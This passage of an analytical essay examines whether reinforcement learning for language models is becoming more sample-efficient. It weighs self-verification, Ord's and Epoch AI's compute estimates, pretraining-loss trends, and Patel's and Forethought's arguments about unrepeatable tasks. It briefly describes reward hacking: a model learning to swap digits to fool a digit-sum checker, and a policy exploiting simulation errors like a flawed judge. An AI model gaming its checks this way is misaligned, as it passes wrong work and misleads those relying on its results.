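New information can enter even when there is no checker. In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) train agents that search for documents. They group an agent's answers by meaning and give each group a weight proportional to

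share of attempts × e^(η × support)

where support measures how well the retrieved documents back the answer, and η sets how much this counts. If five of eight attempts give a wrong answer and three give the right one, the right answer gets more weight once η times its advantage in support exceeds ln(5/3), or about 0.51. This did better than rewards based only on the agent's answers across seven benchmarks and came close to training with known answers. The documents can supply a fact that the model never learned, but misleading documents could also reinforce a mistake.

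The second premise is wrong for questions whose answers follow from information the model already has. If a model can work out slowly that 47 × 86 is 4,042 and then learns to answer immediately, it has gained usable knowledge without learning anything new about the world. AlphaZero did something similar on a much larger scale, starting from the rules of chess.

The training loop has to distinguish correct results from mistakes, and sometimes it can do this without outside help. For example, a model can check its answer to 47 × 86 by adding the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit remains. This reduces 47 to 2 and 86 to 5. Since 2 × 5 is 10, which reduces to 1, the correct answer must also reduce to 1, as 4,042 does. An answer of 4,032 reduces to 9, so it must be wrong. However, 4,402 also reduces to 1, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum. A model trained with only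 this test could therefore learn to swap digits, and the test would not detect the error.

Recognising correct answers also doesn't guarantee a supply of useful new problems. In the strictly filtered self-play runs, fewer than 1% of the model's proposed programs eventually qualified for training. In the run that rewarded the real output, accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 as the model practised on old problems. After that it stopped improving. Letting some invalid programs through didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding new tasks from outside.

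## Whether reinforcement learning is becoming more sample-efficient

A training loop that runs out of useful problems needs new ones from outside, and how many it needs depends on how much the model learns from each. Reinforcement learning could become more sample-efficient through better algorithms, including the architectures and optimisers that also help pretraining. Starting from a smarter base model (the pretrained model that reinforcement learning trains further) could also help, because it may need less practice to master a new task.

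AI companies have good reason to pursue both sample efficiency and robust self-verification, since reinforcement learning has brought them large gains. If they are succeeding, the gap in sample efficiency between AI systems and people may be only one of degree, and already closing. But the companies publish few of the numbers that would show this. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that training may not have become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and he credits most of the progress to wider and better data.

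### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The natural measure is the ratio of the number of samples two methods need to reach the same performance. If an older method needs 100,000 attempts to bring a model to 60% on a set of tasks and a newer one needs 50,000, the newer one is twice as sample-efficient, counted in attempts. The ratio depends on the target score, because one method can learn faster at first but level off at a lower score than the other.

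To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the base model, a researcher would have to train every combination of old and new. These numbers are invented:

| Attempts needed to reach 60% | Older base model | Newer base model |
|---|---|---|
| Older algorithm | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Newer algorithm | 50,000 | 10,000 |

In this example, the newer algorithm halves the number of attempts and the newer base model cuts it to a fifth. A company that changed both at once would see only the combined tenfold reduction, not how much each change contributed. In real results, the algorithm's effect may also depend on the base model. For example, self-distillation from error messages beat GRPO with larger Qwen models but did worse with a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

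A comparison between methods also has to keep the tasks, the checker and any outside help, such as solutions from a teacher, the same. It should count compute separately, since a method can use fewer attempts by training longer on each one. The older method should get as much tuning as the newer one. Two papers report success rates 6.5 percentage points apart for the same small model trained with GRPO on ALFWorld, a gap large enough to mimic or hide a modest improvement.

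Better self-verification can also look like faster learning. A model that has become good at catching its own mistakes will score higher after the same number of attempts, and so will one that is allowed to reason for longer before it answers. Both are real improvements, but they don't show that the model learned more from each score.

### Atari's common yardstick

Research on Atari games came closer to meeting these conditions. DQN, a DeepMind program from 2015 that learned to play from the screen image, used 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Researchers later adopted a test that allows only 400,000 frames, or just under two hours, on each of 26 games. In 2021, EfficientZero came close to DQN's scores within that limit, with about 1/500 as much real play.

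The comparison is convincing because each program started with no training, played the same games and had a fixed allowance of frames. However, the comparison didn't fix compute, and EfficientZero needed less real play partly because it replaced some with simulated play.

Language models have no equivalent because they start from different pretraining data. Some of that data may include problems like those in the test, so two models that begin reinforcement learning at the same score may not be equally prepared.

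One public challenge, the NanoGPT speedrun, fixes the data and the target. People and AI agents compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set level of error as fast as possible. METR's *Notes* include it as a source of evidence on the pace of AI research. But the speedrun covers pretraining and ranks entries by time. A version for reinforcement learning could fix a base model and a set of tasks, then rank entries by the number of attempts.

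ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles presented as small video games, counts the actions a player takes. This measure is closer to the Atari test and allows a direct comparison with people. But it shows how quickly a trained model learns within a session, without any change to its weights. A model may also waste actions because it misreads the screen, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to learn.

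### Faster progress in capabilities

Models have been improving faster on broader measures. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's separate analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer.

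In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, and o3 had a score of 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which is probably correct.

However, a company can get such gains by running far more attempts, even if the model learns no more from each one. The timing fits this explanation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the acceleration of 2024 appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once and then stayed steady, as it might if each had started large-scale reinforcement learning at a different time. Steady gains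 in sample efficiency would more likely have produced a gradual change at both.

### What more training compute buys

Ord estimated the returns to reinforcement learning from charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay of October 2025, he compares two ways of using more compute. One is to train for longer with reinforcement learning. The other is to let the finished model write more before it answers, which increases the compute used for inference, the running of a trained model. Both charts show accuracy on AIME problems, and a later chart for o3 extends the training curve:

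| What increased | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Each tenfold increase in training raised the score by about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference. Matching two tenfold increases in inference therefore takes about four in training, which is how Ord gets his figure of 10,000. Straight lines through the two training results give about 4,300 and 7,400, so 10,000 is right only to the nearest power of ten.

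Ord then extends the estimate to a whole generation of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers have estimated that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times as much inference. Ord again doubles the number of tenfold increases, this time from three to six, which gives a factor of a million for reinforcement learning. This second figure is much less certain because it is the product of several rough estimates.

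Companies could accept such poor returns because they initially used little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached equal compute by July 2025, and Ord expected the other leading companies to do so soon.

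These figures describe how performance rises as a company uses more compute with roughly the same methods. Better sample efficiency would shift or steepen the curve of performance against compute, so poor returns along one curve don't show whether later methods have a better one.

Growth in compute also overstates growth in the number of attempts if each attempt gets longer. Ord notes that reinforcement learning taught models to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one example. If attempts became that much longer during training, 10,000 times the compute would allow only a few hundred times as many attempts.

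### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, but questions the factor of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the amounts of compute. The slopes also depend on only a few points.

Epoch AI adds that a better algorithm can change the slope, and points to a scaling study in which Scaled RL gained more than twice as much accuracy as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's training curve became twice as steep, 100 times more reinforcement learning compute would help as much as 100 times more inference compute, and Ord's extra factor of 100 would disappear.

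This is relevant evidence because it compares two algorithms, whereas the capability scores compare finished products. But the study used much less compute than o1 or o3, and methods that do better in small runs don't always do better in large ones. The study also measures compute, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning more per attempt and how much from using less compute per attempt or update.

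Epoch AI also thinks companies have probably made considerable progress since o3, because OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was a small part of training costs. This inference is plausible, but Epoch AI gives no measurement from a leading company to support it.

It also expects much of the progress to have come from better and more varied training tasks. In September 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described better training environments as a regular source of progress and expected them to sustain the existing trend without speeding it up. A model may well need fewer attempts because its training tasks are better designed, but it might still learn as slowly as before on a task that nobody had prepared for it.

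Finished models now need fewer tokens and less money to reach a given level of performance, but this doesn't show how many attempts they needed in training. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score, and the total cost was about a third as high despite its higher price per token. Shorter attempts could also make reinforcement learning cheaper, since the same number of tokens would cover more scored attempts.

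### The acceleration in pretraining

Much better evidence on base models appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of how well its base models predict text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure is log-perplexity, the models' average surprise per token, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that they had not seen in training. Lower is better. Pachocki proposed using this measure to help set shared safety limits.

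Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models since GPT-3.5, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year at first and about 17% a year afterwards.

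The change may be less sudden than it looks. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, once OpenAI solved that problem, it could apply two years of research at once and train much larger models with computing power it already had. The curve would then bend sharply even if the pace of research had not changed.

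Scores per token may also not be comparable between older and newer models, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but notes that the sample of code is small.

Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't measure the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The loss isn't a direct measure of sample efficiency in pretraining either, because a company can lower it by using more data or a larger model.

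Mowshowitz reads the same graph as showing that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, so most of the progress must have come from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

A better base model could still make reinforcement learning more efficient, even with the same algorithm. Suppose the better model succeeds at a new task in 1% of attempts, and its predecessor in 0.1%. Each score then carries, on average, about seven times as many bits, and the chance that a group of eight attempts includes a success rises from 0.8% to 7.7%. The model would therefore learn from many more of its attempts.

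Experiments with small models support the general idea. Two versions of OLMo-2 started with equal accuracy on synthetic arithmetic, but the one with more task-focused pretraining data gained far more from the same kind of reinforcement learning. This also shows how hard it is to predict the gain from starting accuracy alone.

No one has published this comparison for the base models behind the 2026 acceleration. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say it is unclear how much further progress after pretraining depends on better base models. They think existing base models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a slowdown in pretraining would not necessarily slow progress from later training.

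### Tasks that cannot be repeated

A company with enough compute can often tolerate poor sample efficiency by running more attempts. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that this works only for tasks that are repeatable as well as checkable, which he calls "grindable".

Patel's main evidence is computer use, which means operating ordinary websites and applications. A script can check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return, but Patel says models were improving at such tasks much more slowly than at programming. He thinks a major reason is that other companies' websites are hard to copy for models to practice on.

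Computer use differs from programming in other ways too. Patel acknowledges that pretraining includes less high-quality image and video data, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. He also expects progress to speed up once models can build faithful copies of common applications themselves. If that happens while the models and training methods stay much the same, the speedup will be better evidence for his explanation than the slow progress was.

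Starting a company, winning a court case and running for office are harder to repeat many times. Suppose one kind of company succeeds 10% of the time, and a new strategy would raise this to 15%. Reliably detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 700 attempts with each strategy. A model could make 1,400 attempts at a short programming task in an afternoon. Starting 1,400 companies would take years, and many of them would compete for the same customers. The strategy might also stop working before the results were in.

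That calculation assumes that the founder learns only whether the company survived. In practice, a founder gets feedback from every lost sale and unhappy customer, and can change plans long before the company fails. A model that could interpret such feedback correctly would need far fewer complete attempts. The limit is therefore most severe when intermediate results are misleading, for example when early customers love a product that will never make a profit.

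AI companies hope to avoid the problem by training models on a huge range of repeatable tasks, so that the models generalise and learn to handle unfamiliar tasks within a session. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a sign that the approach may not work well enough, though he admits that he may be reading too much into it. The remark also provides little evidence about whether programming skills carry over to business.

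Patel proposes letting models learn from real work after release. He imagines that by the end of 2027, a model might work with someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or thumbs down. If the week went well, self-distillation would train the base model towards the predictions it makes with the whole week in its context. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a leading company's compute already goes to serving users, without improving the model.

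One yes-or-no verdict a week provides at most 52 bits a year from each user, so the model would have to learn almost entirely from what it worked out during the week. The verdict would only select which weeks to learn from. If the model drew the wrong lesson from a successful week, it would train on its mistake, so learning from weekly verdicts depends on reliable self-verification as well as sample efficiency.

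Patel also suggests a more speculative method he calls dreaming. The model would build a simulation of its workplace and practise there, much as EfficientZero practises inside its model of a game. Errors in the simulation would affect every practice attempt, and a policy could learn to exploit them as it would a flawed judge.

### When the checker is exact

Formal mathematics has neither of these problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

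In this setting, an error can't pass by sounding convincing, a failed attempt uses up only compute, and the problem doesn't change between attempts. A model can therefore try an enormous number of ideas and keep only the steps that pass, without needing to learn much from each failure.

That result shows how much a system can achieve with an exact checker. It doesn't measure sample efficiency, which would require knowing how many attempts the system made and how much it improved after each. A very inefficient learner could also solve Olympiad problems if it started with enough knowledge and made enough attempts. Solving them therefore doesn't show that a model could learn a trade from a few months of ambiguous experience.

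### Could AI research produce better learners?

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a different reason to think that unrepeatable tasks may not be a lasting obstacle. Forethought accepts that today's methods need too much data to learn every job. But it argues that AI systems might become good enough at AI research to invent a far more sample-efficient algorithm, using only experiments inside a data centre. That algorithm could then learn other jobs from about as much experience as a person needs.

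The argument relies on distinguishing a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn either game. The transformer, the design behind most language models, was first used for text and later proved useful for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for hunting and gathering, and people now use it for theoretical physics.

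AlphaZero's success in chess and Go is only weak evidence that its algorithm would work without a simulator, because both games have exact rules and allow unlimited practice. Human learning is a better example of learning without a simulator because it developed in a world where people couldn't repeat their attempts. But that could also be why it works so well there, and an algorithm developed on repeatable digital tasks might lack the same strengths.

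Forethought proposes testing for this directly. Researchers could develop an algorithm on programming and mathematics, try it on very different digital tasks such as online games and specialised accounting software, and keep revising it until it transfers well. They could also include a few real-world tasks. This would be a much better test than a single benchmark, although slow real-world tasks would give few results to learn from.

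Even an efficient learner would need some data about each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. This could work well for jobs where the result of each decision appears within days. But four months is too short to show which of a company founder's decisions were good, and recording more founders doesn't make the results arrive sooner.

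AI research is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. A researcher can rerun a training experiment from the same starting point, change one thing and measure the effect on the loss. Small experiments finish quickly, but ideas that work in small models may fail in large ones, and the largest training runs take months.

In July, a review by METR (2026) found little evidence on whether AI agents could improve the algorithms used in leading models. Most benchmarks had no human baseline, or compared agents with people who had only 8 or 40 hours. Agents can also do well on textbook problems without being able to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimised heavily. Researchers estimated that AI made them about two to four times as productive, but the reports that gave those figures advised great caution. According to Lorica, by November Pachocki thought that AI could contribute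 to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

Poor sample efficiency could slow this process as well. Today's models can work with the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations, examples and programs involving it. If an AI system invents a replacement, there will be no such body of writing, and a few papers may not be enough to teach the next model how to use it. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". AI systems could write the missing material themselves, but that would take considerable compute, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing.

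Forethought expects this tax and the difficulty of producing better-than-human training data to slow an acceleration in AI research but not stop it. It would be surprised if they more than doubled the time the acceleration takes, counting from when AI systems match people at AI research. Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay reaching that point if reinforcement learning generalises poorly. It is also unsure how much more sample-efficient language model training has become, and suspects that better data explains a large part of the measured gains.
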